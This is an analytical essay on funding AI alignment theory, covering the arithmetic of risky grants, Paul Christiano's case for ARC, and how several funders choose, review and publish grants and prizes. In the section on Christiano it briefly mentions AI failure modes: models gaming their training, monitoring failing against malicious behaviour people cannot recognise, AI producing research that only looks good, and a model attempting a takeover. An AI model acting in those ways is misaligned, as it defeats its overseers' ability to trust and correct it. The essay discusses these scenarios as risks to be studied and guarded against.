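The chance of twenty failures in a row is 12 percent if the optimist is right and 82 percent if the pessimist is. After seeing them, a donor who first thought the two equally likely to be right should be 87 percent confident in the pessimist. But a donor who first favored the optimist by ten to one should still think the optimist is more likely to be right. At two such grants a year, it would take ten years to make all twenty.

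Even one success in twenty grants doesn't settle whether the chance of success is 10 percent or 1 percent, because it favours the higher estimate by only 1.6 to 1. The difference between the estimates is large. To break even on a $1 million grant, a success must be worth $10 million if the chance is 10 percent and $100 million if it is 1 percent.

These calculations assume that grants succeed or fail independently, which is unlikely for research agendas that share an assumption. For example, ten grants might all rely on the idea that a theory of ideal reasoning will help people understand neural networks. Suppose this idea has a 20 percent chance of being right. If it is right, each grant has a 50 percent chance of success, and if it is wrong, they all fail. Each grant still has a 10 percent chance of success overall, and the ten grants still average one success. But the chance of at least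 one success drops from 65 percent to 20 percent, because the successes tend to occur together.

Correlation also makes the funder's original judgement almost impossible to check. When the grants are correlated, there is an 80 percent chance that all twenty fail, even if the funder was right to give each one a 10 percent chance of success. The pessimist's figure is 82 percent, so twenty failures are hardly evidence for either view.

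After three failed grants, the chance that the shared assumption is right falls from 20 percent to 3 percent, and the fourth grant has less than a 2 percent chance of success. The first three grants may have been reasonable, but a funder who kept supporting the agenda without a new argument would be helping it drift.

### Christiano's case for ARC

Correlated failure is also the main reason Christiano gives for working on ARC's agenda. In *Returning to ARC*, he estimates a 20 to 30 percent chance that existing methods break down, because he thinks many of them could fail together. For example, capable models might learn to do whatever their training rewards, regardless of how developers adjust the details. Monitoring might fail once people can't recognise malicious behaviour even when someone points it out.

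The Alignment Research Center hopes eventually to use mechanistic estimates to predict how likely a model is to fail catastrophically, and then train the model to lower that probability. Christiano thinks this would probably work even if competitive training always produced models that game their training. If the approach would work when others fail, it is worth more than its chance of success alone suggests.

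Christiano may sound more pessimistic about existing methods in an interview that Patel (2026) summarises in *Paul Christiano*, where he gives no single current approach better than even odds of letting people control superintelligence. Both statements can be true. If three approaches each had a 40 percent chance of working, the chance that at least one works would be 78 percent if they were independent, but only 40 percent if they always failed together. The figures are therefore harder to reconcile the more correlated the methods are, unless the statement in the interview also counts methods that could work but that developers apply badly.

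A donor might reasonably prefer to wait until existing methods fail and better AI systems can help find new ones. Christiano expects that people would then have months or years, probably not decades, to find an alternative, and would spend much of that time on emergencies. AI systems might speed up a lot of work but still produce conceptual research that merely looks good. He also doubts that the failures would teach researchers much. A model that hacks a company to get its reward and one that tries to take over a government could differ only in their abilities.

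One of the two assumptions ARC's plan relies on is that whatever a computation does has a good explanation. For example, a simulation of billiard balls might show them gathering on one side of the table. That would be surprising at first, but in essentially every such case people have eventually understood why. Christiano thinks the same is very likely true of neural networks, even though nobody can yet work out from a large model's weights how often it will solve a simple class of mathematics problems.

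Christiano is much less confident that researchers can find the explanations with reasonable effort. Mathematicians have discovered and reliably explained thousands of patterns by hand. Gradient descent now finds much more complicated patterns, and ARC hopes a similar search can find their explanations. He puts the odds of this below even. The history of mathematics is encouraging but may be a poor guide, because people could only discover patterns simple enough to notice, and those may also be the easiest to explain.

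Overall, he gives ARC about a 10 percent chance of achieving its most ambitious goals before AI makes human researchers obsolete. He estimates that its work over the next few years will reduce the risk of an AI takeover by a couple of percent, for example from 20 percent to 19.6 percent. In that example, the work would have a 1 in 250 chance of preventing a takeover.

If ARC has a 10 percent chance of success, success would halve the risk, and there is a 40 percent chance that success depends on ARC doing the work now, then the expected reduction is 0.10 × 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.02, or 2 percent of the risk. If any one of the three figures is ten times too high, so is the result. The 0.5 and 0.4 are illustrative, since Christiano says that success would cut the risk "by a lot" and that ARC's work now makes success significantly more likely. His estimate also includes some smaller benefits.

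Christiano's argument from neglectedness is that the safety community undervalues this type of work, though he doesn't claim that everyone should do it. He thinks one of the main arguments against joining a project like ARC is that people could instead do a lot to reduce the risk by improving how developers use existing methods.

### Which estimates an outsider could check

Donors have to treat these numbers differently, because some of them will meet evidence soon and others never will.

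| Christiano's estimate | What an outsider could check |
|---|---|
| 20–30% that existing methods break down | Whether they do, perhaps too late to help |
| Very likely that everything a computation does has a good explanation | Very little, because a missing explanation may still turn up |
| Less than 50% that finding explanations is practical | Whether ARC can explain small networks, and how fast the cost grows for larger ones |
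| About 10% that ARC achieves its most ambitious goals in time | Whether it does, but not whether 10% was a sensible estimate |
| Risk falls from 20% to 19.6% | Nothing directly |
| A significant chance that failure shows within 6–12 months | Whether ARC reports a failure by then |

The reduction in risk is the figure that matters most to a donor and the hardest to check. Even someone who could rerun history would need more than 150,000 runs with ARC, and as many without it, to detect such a small difference reliably.

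The prediction about failure is far more useful, although "significant" is vague. Suppose it means that if ARC's approach is going to fail, there is a 50 percent chance that the failure will be clear within a year, and that an approach that will succeed never looks like a failure. If a year passes without a clear failure, the chance of success rises from 10 percent to about 18 percent. If ARC does report a failure, donors can move their money years earlier than they otherwise might. Donors would learn more from either result than from several ordinary failed grants.

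However, ARC will have a large say in what counts as failure. Christiano has named some markers. One is explaining the tiny AlgZoo models. Another is whether a method scales as well as the training process itself, since ARC is prepared to give up on any that doesn't. He has not set dates for them. Before giving money, a donor could ask ARC to set dates and to say which results would make it change course.

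Without such markers, supporters and critics can struggle to find anything observable to disagree about. One commenter on Christiano's post was "pretty confident that this will fail". Christiano answered that it might well fail, which is consistent with a 10 percent chance of success.

### Small probabilities and optimistic applicants

The same arithmetic that supports a bet with a 10 percent chance of success can support bets with absurdly small chances. In the interview published by Wiblin and Harris, Karnofsky mentions an estimate by the charity evaluator GiveWell that a few thousand dollars can prevent an infant's death. At $5,000 each, $10 million would prevent 2,000 deaths. Suppose an AI takeover would kill all eight billion people. A $10 million research grant would then prevent as many deaths, on average, if it reduced the chance of a takeover by one in four million. Almost any group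 could claim to reduce the chance by that much, and nobody could show that the claim was wrong.

This objection is much weaker against Christiano's numbers. His 1 in 250 is 16,000 times larger than one in four million, and people often make career and business decisions on a 10 percent chance. The objection applies when an estimate could be a thousand times too high and no one could tell. A funder can guard against this by asking for at least one uncertain step whose estimated odds could soon change with new evidence, such as whether ARC can explain small networks, and by refusing to rely on the size of the possible success alone.

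A funder also has to compare the project with other uses of the money, so Dewey's 10 percent estimate for MIRI's agenda left him ambivalent about funding more of it.

The calculation may also leave out harm. So far it has assumed that a failed project loses only its budget, but one commenter on Christiano's post warned that compact explanations of how AI systems do difficult things could help developers build such systems more cheaply. Suppose a project has a 10 percent chance of doing 100 units of good and a 20 percent chance of doing 60 units of harm. Its average effect is then 10 − 12 = −2 units. Karnofsky's question about the worst plausible case is meant to identify such harm, but it is useful only if somebody outside the project helps to answer it.

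Another problem is that the estimates often come from the people asking for support. Christiano runs ARC and used the post to recruit staff. To return to ARC, he also set aside much of his work advising governments and AI developers, so he probably believes what he wrote. But sincere applicants can mislead a funder who chooses among many. Suppose a hundred groups each have a 1 percent chance of success, and their honest estimates are wrong by up to a factor of ten in either direction. A funder that picks the groups with the highest estimates will mostly support those that claim close to 10 percent, and all of them will be too optimistic.

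Past forecasts are of limited help. In 2021 Christiano gave a 25 percent chance of a major advance on ELK within a year. Even if one counts the result as a miss, it favours a critic who had said 5 percent by only about 1.3 to 1.

Many smaller forecasts would be more informative. In 2018 Karnofsky said that his staff had to write down numerical predictions for each grant, along with how and when they would judge its progress. Suppose a funder makes a hundred unrelated predictions, each with 70 percent confidence, and only 50 come true. Bad luck could hardly explain that, and the problem could be clear before any grant was old enough to have produced a hit. These predictions might only cover whether a group hires people or finishes a project, but they would show whether to trust the funder's confidence.

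### Reasons for neglect

Hits-based funders look for neglected problems because the first few researchers on a problem can usually achieve more than the thousandth. But a problem may be neglected because knowledgeable people looked at it and decided it was hopeless. Karnofsky warned that a funder with a superficial understanding would be drawn to projects that others had rejected for good reasons.

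How much a lack of other funding should worry a donor depends on how many funders have considered the problem. Suppose a donor thinks a problem has a 50 percent chance of being promising. Five other funders then study it independently, and each would support a promising problem half the time and an unpromising one a tenth of the time. If all five decline, the chance that the problem is promising falls to about 5 percent. If none of them has studied it, the chance stays at 50 percent. The problem gets no money from them in either case, so the donor has to find out whether they studied it and declined.

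Why a field of research is neglected also matters. Karnofsky thought that governments and other funders had neglected research on the pill because contraception was highly controversial. The controversy was no reason to expect the research to fail.

The reasons for neglecting alignment theory are less reassuring. Few people can evaluate it, which may keep good work from attracting money but has little to do with whether the work will succeed. Many researchers also avoid it because it is very hard. Christiano calls ARC's agenda and other ambitious attempts to explain neural networks extremely hard, and understands why people choose more pragmatic work. Some of those people know the subject well, so their choice is evidence against the approach as well as a reason it needs money.

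A neglected research area can also stop being neglected. Coefficient Giving's $160 million grant to Resolution weakens any general claim that nobody will pay for alignment theory, though it doesn't make ARC's particular problem crowded. A funder following Karnofsky's advice would ask whether its money will fund research that wouldn't otherwise happen or merely replace another donor's money.

### What happened when biologists had more freedom

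The best evidence on whether tolerating failure leads to more large successes comes from biology. In 1980 Mario Capecchi of the University of Utah asked the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) to fund three projects. Reviewers liked two of them and urged him to drop the third, an attempt to alter chosen genes in mammalian cells. He put almost all his effort into the third. Four years later he had strong evidence that it could work, and the reviewers of his next application wrote, "We are glad that you didn't follow our advice." In 2007 he shared a Nobel Prize for the work.

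Capecchi took a large risk, since his funding would have ended if he had failed. *Incentives and Creativity* (Azoulay, Graff Zivin and Manso, 2009) tested whether scientists produce more breakthroughs when their funder makes it safer to take such risks. It studied 73 biologists whom the Howard Hughes Medical Institute, a private nonprofit, appointed between 1993 and 1995. The institute usually funded people for five years at a time, let them change projects, gave them detailed feedback and reviewed them leniently at first. Those it dropped received two more years of support while they looked for other money. The NIH typically paid for defined projects and was less forgiving at renewal.

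Azoulay and colleagues drew the comparison group from 393 scientists who had won prestigious prizes early in their careers and still depended largely on NIH grants. They removed people in either group who had no close counterpart in the other, which left 69 Howard Hughes scientists and 348 prizewinners. They then gave more weight to the prizewinners who most resembled the Howard Hughes scientists and compared how each group's output changed.

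The preferred estimate is that Howard Hughes funding increased the number of papers by 39 percent and the number among the most-cited 1 percent by 97 percent. The Howard Hughes scientists also produced 35 percent more "flops", papers that ranked below their own least-cited earlier work, and their research topics overlapped less with what they had studied before. Their output stayed close to the comparison group's for about three years and began to diverge only after four or five, so a funder who judged the programme after three years would have concluded that it made no difference.

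The flops matter because a programme that only picked the best scientists should get more hits without more flops. But people who write more papers will also write more weak ones. Total output rose by about 25 percent and flops by 31 to 37 percent under the methods that Azoulay and colleagues used to count flops. The share of papers that flopped therefore rose only slightly, which is weaker evidence of risk-taking than the 35 percent figure suggests.

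The estimated 97 percent increase in top papers is also in doubt. The blog Nintil points out that, before their appointments, the Howard Hughes scientists had more than twice as many top papers per person as the prizewinners. Weighting can correct for differences in the data but not for everything a selection panel noticed about a candidate. Some prizewinners may have matched the Howard Hughes scientists only because they had been lucky so far, in which case their results would later decline. A simpler before-and-after comparison in the same study puts the increase at 43 percent. Azoulay and colleagues trust this figure less because the Howard Hughes scientists were already improving faster, but the difference between the two estimates shows how much the result depends on the method.

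Prestige explains a little of the effect. The journalist Bob Grant reports on a later study in which papers published just before a Howard Hughes appointment received 12 percent more citations than expected. That difference is probably too small to explain most of the increase in top papers.

It is less clear whether the approach is good value. The Howard Hughes scientists did not publish more papers per dollar than those with NIH funding. Nintil also reviews evaluations of the NIH's Pioneer Award, which gives selected scientists five years of flexible funding. Experts rated the winners' best papers more highly than those of similar scientists with ordinary grants, but the same money spread over randomly chosen ordinary grants would have paid for about twice as many papers. About 80 percent of unsuccessful applicants still pursued their ideas at least partly, so even a project that sounds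 too risky for other funders may not depend on the award.

This evidence supports giving good researchers several years and the freedom to change direction. It is much weaker support for funding projects that will fail nine times out of ten, because most of these biologists kept producing useful papers. In one evaluation, only 6 of 21 Pioneer winners thought their projects had failed. Azoulay and colleagues also caution that their results may not apply to less exceptional scientists. The detailed feedback took up a great deal of elite reviewers' time, they add, and alignment theory has few such reviewers.

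The Howard Hughes institute was also stricter at the second review than at the first. It dropped about 16 percent of the scientists after their first term and 28 percent of the rest after their second. Achievements during the previous term made a clear difference to the decision only at the second review. A donor to alignment theory can easily copy the lenient first review, but copying the stricter second one requires some way of recognising success.

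Nintil describes a model by Vilkkumaa and colleagues in which a funder gets the most breakthroughs by starting many projects and quickly ending those that show little promise. This works if the pool of projects is fixed, but researchers who expect an early review may never propose a project that needs five years to show results, and the funder won't know which projects it missed.

In AI safety, a breakthrough that takes five years may come too late. Patel reports that Christiano sees a one in three chance that AI powerful enough to overthrow a government will exist within a year if there is no slowdown. A donor who shares that view can still let theorists decide how they work, but needs early tests like the one Christiano proposes for ARC.

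## How funders choose, renew and look back on grants

Few grants to theory groups include an early test of that kind. Usually a funder reads an application, consults people it trusts and picks a sum, then does the same a year or two later when the money runs out. These routine decisions are a funder's main chance to act on what it has learned about a group.

### A committee that averaged its votes

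At Open Philanthropy, a programme officer normally investigated a grant and made the case for it to senior staff. Its *Our Grantmaking So Far* describes a "50/40/10 rule" for how convincing the case had to be. Senior staff had to understand and support the case for at least half of an officer's grantmaking. Up to 40 percent could go to grants that senior staff could easily imagine supporting if they knew more, and up to 10 percent could go to grants that needed only basic checks.

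By 2019 Open Philanthropy was struggling to decide how much to give its largest grantees in the effective altruism community, including MIRI, so it tried a committee. The foundation's *Committee for Effective Altruism Support* explains that the members were staff and trusted outside advisers who knew the organisations. They read the organisations' submissions and met to discuss them. Each member then proposed how to divide a set budget among the grantees, with the option of saving some for later, and the foundation averaged the proposals.

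Averaging the amounts members would give lets unpopular bets get some funding. If four of five members would give a group nothing and the fifth would give it $5 million, the group gets $1 million, whereas a majority vote would give it nothing. Averaging also cancels some mistakes. If five members each misjudge the right amount by about $1 million in unrelated ways, their average will typically be wrong by about $450,000. But if they all rely on the same overoptimistic application, the average will be as wrong as any one of them.

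The committee set the size of two grants to MIRI. *Machine Intelligence Research Institute — General Support (2019)* (2019) announced $2,652,500 over two years, and in 2020 Open Philanthropy gave another $7,703,750. By then MIRI had stopped sharing most of its new results. Open Philanthropy publicly explained both grants the same way, saying that it saw the basic pros and cons much as before and that the committee's combined judgements had set the amount. It used the same wording for $7.5 million in grants to the Centre for Effective Altruism, which supports the wider movement.

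The committee could still have judged MIRI's budget, hiring, plans and leadership. MIRI could also have shown members unpublished work in confidence, as it had with logical induction in 2016, but the foundation didn't say whether this happened. The pros and cons the foundation referred to came from earlier write-ups, in which the strongest new evidence was one reviewer's opinion of logical induction.

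The 2017 grant was worth $1.25 million a year. By MIRI's count, the foundation's support rose to $4.38 million a year for 2020 and 2021. An outsider can learn very little about the research from this increase, because a richer funder and a grantee with more staff to pay could produce the same one.

Open Philanthropy admitted that it was not giving these organisations the oversight it would have liked, and that other donors sometimes overestimated the depth of its investigations. It hoped that involving more people would improve accountability. It ended the committee in February 2022 and gave the work to two of its grantmaking teams.

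### Recommenders who value each extra dollar

The Survival and Flourishing Fund also combines several people's judgements, but gives more weight to enthusiasm. In 2025, twelve recommenders assessed applications for Jaan Tallinn (Survival and Flourishing Fund, *SFF-2025 S-Process Recommendations Announcement*, 2025). Each recommender estimates how much good the first dollar to each applicant would do and how quickly the value of further dollars falls. Tallinn similarly estimates how much to rely on each recommender, and he can adjust the final amounts.

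In earlier rounds, software then simulated the spending in steps of $1,000. At each step, it assigned $1,000 from a recommender's share to the applicant that recommender thought would use it best, taking into account what everyone had already given.

Suppose two recommenders each direct $100,000, and the applicants are a theory group and a group that tests AI models. The first recommender is enthusiastic about theory and thinks the first dollar to the theory group does 10 units of good, with the value of each further dollar falling steadily to zero at $100,000. For the testing group, this recommender's value starts at 5 and falls to zero at $200,000. The second recommender thinks the theory is worthless and would give everything to the testing group.

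At first each recommender funds a different group. After each has spent about $67,000, the enthusiast values the next dollar to either group at 3.3 units, and so starts dividing the money between them. The theory group ends up with $80,000 and the testing group with $120,000.

If Open Philanthropy's committee held the same opinions, each member would propose a way to divide the whole $200,000. The enthusiast would propose $80,000 for theory and the sceptic nothing, so theory would get the average, $40,000. Theory gets twice as much in the simulation because the enthusiast can leave most of the testing group's funding to the sceptic. The simulation's method suits research that few people see any value in, but it also lets one mistaken enthusiast keep a group going.

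Applicants have a reason to ask for more than they need. In the example, if the theory group persuades the enthusiast that it could use $200,000 before extra money becomes worthless, it gets $100,000 instead of $80,000, even though nobody thinks better of its research.

The Survival and Flourishing Fund recommended $34.33 million in 2025. It published the amount for each organisation, with separate figures for its three groups of recommenders, but gave no reasons. Asterisks mark the two grants that at least one recommender wanted to oppose publicly, neither of which went to an alignment theory group. Recommenders may publish their own assessments if they protect colleagues' anonymity and applicants' privacy, so how much donors learn depends on which recommenders have the time and inclination to write.

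The Survival and Flourishing Fund requires past grantees to apply again and warns them that different people, who may have different opinions, will probably read the new application. New readers can judge a group afresh, but the change makes it harder to compare what the group promised with what it did.

### The Long-Term Future Fund and its first outside evaluation

The Long-Term Future Fund makes much smaller grants, often to one person. Its *April 2019* (2019) reports $875,150 for 21 grantees, whom the managers chose through independent votes and discussion aimed at consensus. In the fund's *August 2019* (2019), the manager who most wanted a grant usually wrote the public explanation. Readers therefore get the best available case for a grant but may never learn why another manager had doubts.

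By November 2019 the Long-Term Future Fund was publishing what it called short write-ups of its grants. One was for a $30,000 grant for independent research on agent foundations. The fund began its case for the grant with the researcher's attendance at three summer programmes, two of them MIRI's, and the research ideas that came out of them. Funders may have little other evidence for judging someone with no published results.

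Nuño Sempere, an independent evaluator, tried to find out what had happened to grants from the Long-Term Future Fund's November 2018 and April 2019 rounds in *2018-2019 Long-Term Future Fund Grantees* (2021). He searched Google, LessWrong and the Effective Altruism Forum for each grantee and compared the results with what one could have expected from the grant. He judged 23 grants on all subjects, not just alignment theory.

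| Result | Grants | Money | Share of money |
|---|---|---|---|
| More successful than expected | 6 | $178,500 | 22% |
| As successful as expected | 5 | $147,250 | 18% |
| Not as successful as hoped | 3 | $80,000 | 10% |
| Not successful | 3 | $110,000 | 13% |
| Very little information | 6 | $287,900 | 36% |

Eleven of the 23 grants, or 48 percent, met or beat expectations. If all six grants with little information had also done so, the figure would be 74 percent. Sempere first assumed that a lack of information meant failure, but when he followed up on some of these grants, he found that a few had produced work that was unpublished or hard to find. An evaluator who relies on web searches will therefore underrate the researchers whom mission-funded grants are supposed to free from publishing.

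The standard was also modest. A grant could count as a success by slightly exceeding low expectations, which put it in the same category as a breakthrough. For example, Sempere rated a $39,000 grant to Robert Miles, who makes videos about alignment, as more successful than expected because average views had grown from about 20,000 to 107,000. It was still unclear whether the videos had produced any researchers or donors. Sempere put the overall success rate at 30 to 40 percent, which somewhat disappointed him, but he thought it might mean the fund was taking the right amount of risk. A hits-based funder would need to know whether any of the successes was large enough to make up for the failures, which these categories can't show.

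Sempere gave his grant-by-grant assessments to some of the fund's managers, and some found them at least somewhat useful. He did not publish them, because a mistaken verdict could hurt someone who had taken a reasonable risk. This is a good reason to protect individuals, but donors can't tell from the totals alone which of the managers' judgements were good. He was surprised that neither the fund nor a large donor had already done a similar study.

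### The 2015 call for proposals

The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with risks from powerful technologies, ran an early competition that looked more like academic funding. Elon Musk provided about $6 million for it. *Future of Life Institute grant* (2015), by the charity evaluator GiveWell, reports that nearly 300 teams applied and that an expert panel chose 37 projects after two rounds of review. One was a MIRI project led by Fallenstein. Open Philanthropy, then part of GiveWell, added $1,186,000 because it thought good proposals would otherwise go unfunded.

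The rules affected who applied. The institute told finalists that proposals under $100,000 had a better chance, and several applicants told Open Philanthropy that they were considering withdrawing. Some strong proposals from leading institutions were absent from the next round. GiveWell suspected that the pressure to keep budgets low was one reason the winners included little work on deep learning.

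About a year and a half into the projects, Open Philanthropy published a review of its grant. The foundation estimated that about eight of the 37 projects had been below the cut-off before it contributed. Judging by their first-year reports, six had gone fairly well and two had made less progress than expected. The foundation did not name the projects, to avoid harming anyone's reputation on the basis of rough impressions.

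The review was more useful on what the money had changed. Eight grants had gone to people or groups in the effective altruism community who would probably have done similar work anyway. The foundation also became more worried about academics who describe their existing research as safety research to get a grant. Counting publications would not reveal either problem. The institute could report 43 peer-reviewed papers, but that figure doesn't show how many would have been written without the competition.

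However, the evidence was thin and the judges were not independent. Grantees had written the progress reports. Daniel Dewey had helped the institute run the competition before he joined Open Philanthropy, where he helped assess the results. He had low confidence in many of his judgements because he had not studied the projects in depth. Open Philanthropy's main contact for the competition thought taking part had been worth the money, but was less sure it had been worth the substantial time he spent on it.

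### A donor who compared the charities

Neither of these evaluations addressed where to give next, the question most individual donors have. A donor writing as Larks began comparing AI safety charities in 2016. Larks read each organisation's papers from that year, compared them with its budget, and considered whether someone else would have written them anyway.

MIRI did well on this last test, because hardly anyone outside it would have worked on the same problems. Larks admitted not really following the mathematics of "Inductive Coherence", but found logical induction very impressive. Larks also criticised Open Philanthropy's 2016 assessment for not comparing MIRI with any other organisation, and proposed that every group publish a short annual statement, which donors could use without understanding the proofs. It would give the group's goals, how far it had met the previous year's goals,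 and three years of income and spending.

The yearly comparisons ended after the 2021 edition. They depended on one volunteer's willingness to read a rapidly growing literature. The volunteer mainly judged published papers, and so had little basis for assessing MIRI once it kept most of its results private.

### Milestones and expert panels

Government programmes rely less on trust in particular people. In the Alignment Project, specialists called research sponsors help applicants improve their proposals, and a panel independent of the sponsors judges the final versions. Under the UK AI Security Institute's *The Alignment Project Application Guidance*, the institute normally pays monthly in arrears, once the researchers have reported on agreed milestones, and at the end it checks whether they have achieved all the agreed outcomes.

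A related programme on protecting the systems and infrastructure in which people use AI had even more review. UK AISI reports that more than 150 external reviewers cut over 300 applications to 82, and an expert panel then helped to choose 20. A funder can find this many reviewers when the subject overlaps with established fields such as computer security, but agent foundations has far fewer qualified reviewers.

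Milestones work best when researchers can list the steps in advance. Logical induction began with Garrabrant noticing that two reasonable requirements conflicted, and no project plan would have included that. A theorist could still promise to produce, by a certain date, either a definition that meets both requirements or an account of why the attempts failed. Milestones would fit theory fairly well if the institute paid for an honest account of failure as readily as for a definition. If it paid only for success, applicants would learn to promise results they already had.

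The programme was hard to plan around. In February 2026 the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) said that applications for a second round would open that summer. In a later notice, *The Alignment Project*, it told applicants that it was unlikely to run a similar programme in 2026, though it expected to offer other academic grants. The notice gave no reason for the change.

The Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a British public body that funds ambitious research, explained a larger change in much more detail. Its £59 million Safeguarded AI programme set out to show that AI systems could do useful work under mathematical guarantees of safety. One part of the programme would develop the necessary machine learning. ARIA paid up to five teams to spend three and a half months preparing proposals for it, and its *TA2 Phase 2 programme solicitation call* (2025) offered the winner a single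 £18 million grant.

ARIA then cancelled the competition. In ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), programme director David Dalrymple explains that for a year AI companies' models had improved faster than he expected. He now thought many of the capabilities he had planned to fund would soon exist anyway, and that he would more likely than not reject every applicant. A colleague asked, "What if we just stop it right now?", and ARIA's chief executive agreed.

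Dalrymple's successor, Nora Ammann, published a revised plan, *Safeguarded AI*, in May 2026. The £18 million went to tools that help people and AI systems write and check mathematical proofs about software and machines. Ammann explained that countries had become less likely to agree in time to use powerful AI only behind verified safeguards, so the programme would focus on making society more resilient.

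This is the clearest explanation any of these funders has given for changing course. ARIA named the failed assumption, cited public measurements of AI progress, and said where the money would go instead. The teams lost the chance to compete for the grant they had spent months preparing for, but awarding £18 million for work the director no longer thought valuable would have been worse.

The programme now gets results much faster. According to ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* page, teams in its cybersecurity competition will work in eight-week cycles while a separate team attacks the software they have verified. A successful attack shows a flaw in the software or in the assumptions behind the proof, whereas a theory of ideal reasoning can't be tested by this kind of attack in eight weeks.

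### Dependence on one or two funders

Open Philanthropy had earlier aimed to cover only about half of MIRI's budget, but it provided roughly 60 percent of what MIRI expected to spend in 2020 and 2021. Another funder, the Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative, gave MIRI $300,000 in 2020, half of the $600,000 MIRI had expected. MIRI could absorb that shortfall, which was about 4 percent of a year's budget, but losing its largest funder would have forced deep cuts.

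Smaller groups are more exposed. In 2025 the Survival and Flourishing Fund recommended about $1.7 million for six efforts in or near agent foundations:

| Recipient | Recommended amount |
|---|---|
| Eisenstat Research Program | $593,000 |
| John Wentworth | $258,000 |
| Agent Foundations Field Network, two projects | $244,000 |
| David Lorell | $230,000 |
| James Payor | $202,000 |
| CORAL | $140,000 |

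This was about 5 percent of the round, but a large amount for a field with eight full-time staff in the 2025 count. All of it came from Tallinn.

Renewal under this system depends a good deal on luck. Suppose a group needs at least one enthusiastic recommender to survive, each of twelve recommenders has a 10 percent chance of being enthusiastic, and the fund picks twelve new people every year. Even if its work stays equally good, the group has a 72 percent chance of surviving one round and a 37 percent chance of surviving three. A theorist who loses funding because the recommenders changed learns nothing from it about the research. The real odds may be better, since some recommenders return. Three of the six people named in the Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF-2024 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2024) served again in 2025.

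A second funder gives a group more security and a second opinion. The Long-Term Future Fund supported Ought, a nonprofit that tested alignment ideas in practical applications, partly because almost all of Ought's money came from two sources (*Long Term Future Fund April 2019 grant decisions*, 2019). The Survival and Flourishing Fund now makes part of many grants conditional on outside donations. In 2025 it recommended $1,607,000 for MIRI, of which $1,392,000 was conditional. These conditions bring in more donors, though the new donors may simply trust the first funder's judgement.

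### When grantmakers know the grantees

Someone who understands agent foundations well enough to judge a grant has probably worked with the applicant, or would like to. In 2015 GiveWell disclosed that Soares, then MIRI's executive director, shared a house with two GiveWell research analysts, and that a third analyst was his predecessor at MIRI. Larks found Open Philanthropy's later disclosures about MIRI "painful to read". Open Philanthropy then stopped publishing such details, but the relationships presumably continued. It described its 2019 committee as "a small set of close-in people".

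The Survival and Flourishing Fund's 2025 recommenders included Soares and Malo Bourgon, both leaders of MIRI. In at least one earlier round, recommenders with a conflict of interest could answer questions about an organisation but could not fund it. In 2025, the group that included Soares and Bourgon gave MIRI $46,000, while a separate group, which concentrated on preventing AI from centralising power, gave it $1,561,000.

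Organisations close to MIRI are harder cases. Half of the grant to the Eisenstat Research Program went through MIRI, and recommenders in Soares and Bourgon's group contributed $251,000 of the total. Soares and Bourgon may have contributed none of that $251,000, but outsiders can't check because the fund doesn't publish figures for individual recommenders. Three of the twelve recommenders were anonymous. Anonymity may have let them judge more frankly, but it prevents outsiders from looking for their connections to applicants.

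Choosing grant evaluators with no ties to the field would remove most conflicts of interest, but also much of the expertise. When the Long-Term Future Fund wanted to assess AI safety applications more carefully, it appointed Adam Gleave, a doctoral student at an AI safety centre in Berkeley, and Asya Bergal, a researcher at another safety organisation (Long-Term Future Fund, 2020). Both had relevant knowledge because they worked in the field they would be funding. Even Sempere, who evaluated the same fund from outside, left out five grants because of perceived conflicts of interest. They were worth $195,000, about a fifth of the money in the two rounds under review.

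The Alignment Project has a better model, in which a sponsor who knows the applicant can explain the work and help improve the proposal, but someone else decides. A small foundation could do the same by letting a theorist's colleagues explain the work to an outside mathematician with no stake in the result.

### How much reasoning funders publish

Open Philanthropy published less about its grants to MIRI as they grew. The $500,000 grant of 2016 came with a long explanation and expert reviews, but the $7.7 million grant of 2020 came with four sentences, only one of which dealt with the reasons.

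| Decision | What the funder published |
|---|---|
| 2015 call for proposals | Reasons, reservations and personal connections |
| MIRI grant, 2016 | Reasons and anonymised expert reviews |
| MIRI grants, 2019 and 2020 | Amounts and a brief reference to earlier reasons |
| Long-Term Future Fund, 2019 | Explanations, usually by each grant's keenest supporter |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund, 2025 | Amounts, method and a few marked objections |
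| Alignment Project, first round | Criteria, payment rules and a list of winners |
| ARIA's cancelled competition, 2025 | Reasons for stopping and the new plan |

The newer funders publish a lot about their procedures. An applicant to the Alignment Project knows much more about how the institute will decide than MIRI could have known about its funder in 2016. But a donor who wants to know whether a particular theory group deserves support learns more from one informed reviewer's reasons than from a good set of rules.

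Long explanations take staff time, and they can embarrass grantees or discourage frank advice. A funder could avoid most of these problems by publishing two or three forecasts with each grant and adding a sentence about each forecast when it decides whether to renew. For MIRI in 2019, one forecast could have given the chance that an outside expert, reading its private results in confidence, would judge that it had made substantial progress within two years. Open Philanthropy's staff were already recording forecasts for each grant, so the foundation would mainly have had to choose which to publish.

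## Prizes judged by experts

When a funder reviews a grant, it learns mostly about people it already pays. With a prize, the sponsor describes a problem, invites anyone to work on it and pays for the best entries. For a group with an open-ended problem, the entries show whether outsiders understand it, have ideas the group missed, and can find mistakes in the group's reasoning. ARC offered such a prize in early 2022 for work on eliciting latent knowledge.

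### ARC's offer

The Alignment Research Center (ARC) offered $5,000 to $50,000 for a new training strategy, just after publishing its report on the vault and the diamond, in which every training strategy had a counterexample. Entrants didn't have to solve the whole problem. A proposal earned $5,000 if it handled every counterexample that ARC had already described. The $50,000 was for a proposal that ARC had not considered and that either looked promising enough or could be defeated only with a new idea. ARC also offered amounts in between for new counterexamples and for entries that made the problem clearer.

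The standard could rise during the contest. If several people submitted similar ideas, ARC might publish the idea with a counterexample that later entries had to handle. ARC also paid $11,000 to four people for ideas they had already suggested, and added the counterexamples to those ideas to its list. Entrants could send a rough outline and ask whether it might qualify.

This was an unusually clear target for conceptual research, but ARC still had to decide what counted as a new counterexample. It warned entrants that the rules weren't fully precise and that it would award prizes at its discretion.

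In the first round, ARC judged 30 proposals from 25 people, all submitted before 14 January, and gave $70,000 to eight people. The largest prize was $20,000, for a proposal from Sam Marks (*ELK First Round Contest Winners*, 2022). Holden Karnofsky would have received $15,000 but was ineligible because he sat on ARC's board.

### The winning strategies and what broke them

The Alignment Research Center (ARC) had received 197 proposals by the mid-February deadline. ARC's *ELK prize results* announced 32 prizes of $5,000 to $20,000 and 24 honourable mentions of $1,000. The awards totalled $274,000, and nobody won $50,000.

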